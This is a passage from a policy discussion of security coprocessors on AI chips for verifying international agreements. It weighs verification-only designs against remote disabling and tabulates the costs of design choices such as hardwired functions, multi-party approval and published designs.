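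Many agreements would need only verification. If a coprocessor can sign reports but can't stop the chip, an attacker who takes it over can't use it to shut down an adversary's data centers. Owners would also have less reason to fear it. Foreign buyers would still worry about spying, because a coprocessor that measures training may have to read confidential data. A location check needs much less access but reveals much less about what the chip is doing.

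### What each design choice would cost

| Design choice | Prediction it would weaken | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the firmware small, prove it correct where possible and leave out remote logins | Severe flaws after sale | Fewer functions, and more work before release |
| Put the coprocessor on a replaceable part | Flaws that need a new AI chip | Easier for an owner to separate from the chip |
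| Issue signed exemptions for individual chips and disclose how many there are | Hidden exemptions that others can use | Governments reveal something about their sensitive computing |
| Fix the list of functions in hardware | New jobs for the processor | Rules cannot keep up with changes in AI |
| Require several parties, including owners, to approve new functions | New jobs for the processor | Slower decisions, and any party may be able to block a needed change |
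| Limit the coprocessor to verification | Attempts to disable it; fear of a remote kill switch | Governments can respond only after a violation |
| Publish the design and let buyers examine sample chips | Suspicion of a backdoor | Chip makers give up secrets, and attackers can study the design too |

Some of these choices conflict. A replaceable coprocessor is easier to repair, but a government that wants to enforce limits on an unwilling owner would prefer one on the same piece of silicon as the AI chip. Hardwiring the coprocessor's functions reassures buyers that nobody will add surveillance later, but correcting a mistake in those functions would require new silicon.

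A coprocessor that can only verify how chips are used would suit an agreement between governments better than a campaign against smugglers, who may not care if a report is missing. To stop smuggled chips from running, a government would need a coprocessor that could disable them, and foreign buyers have the most reason to fear that kind.
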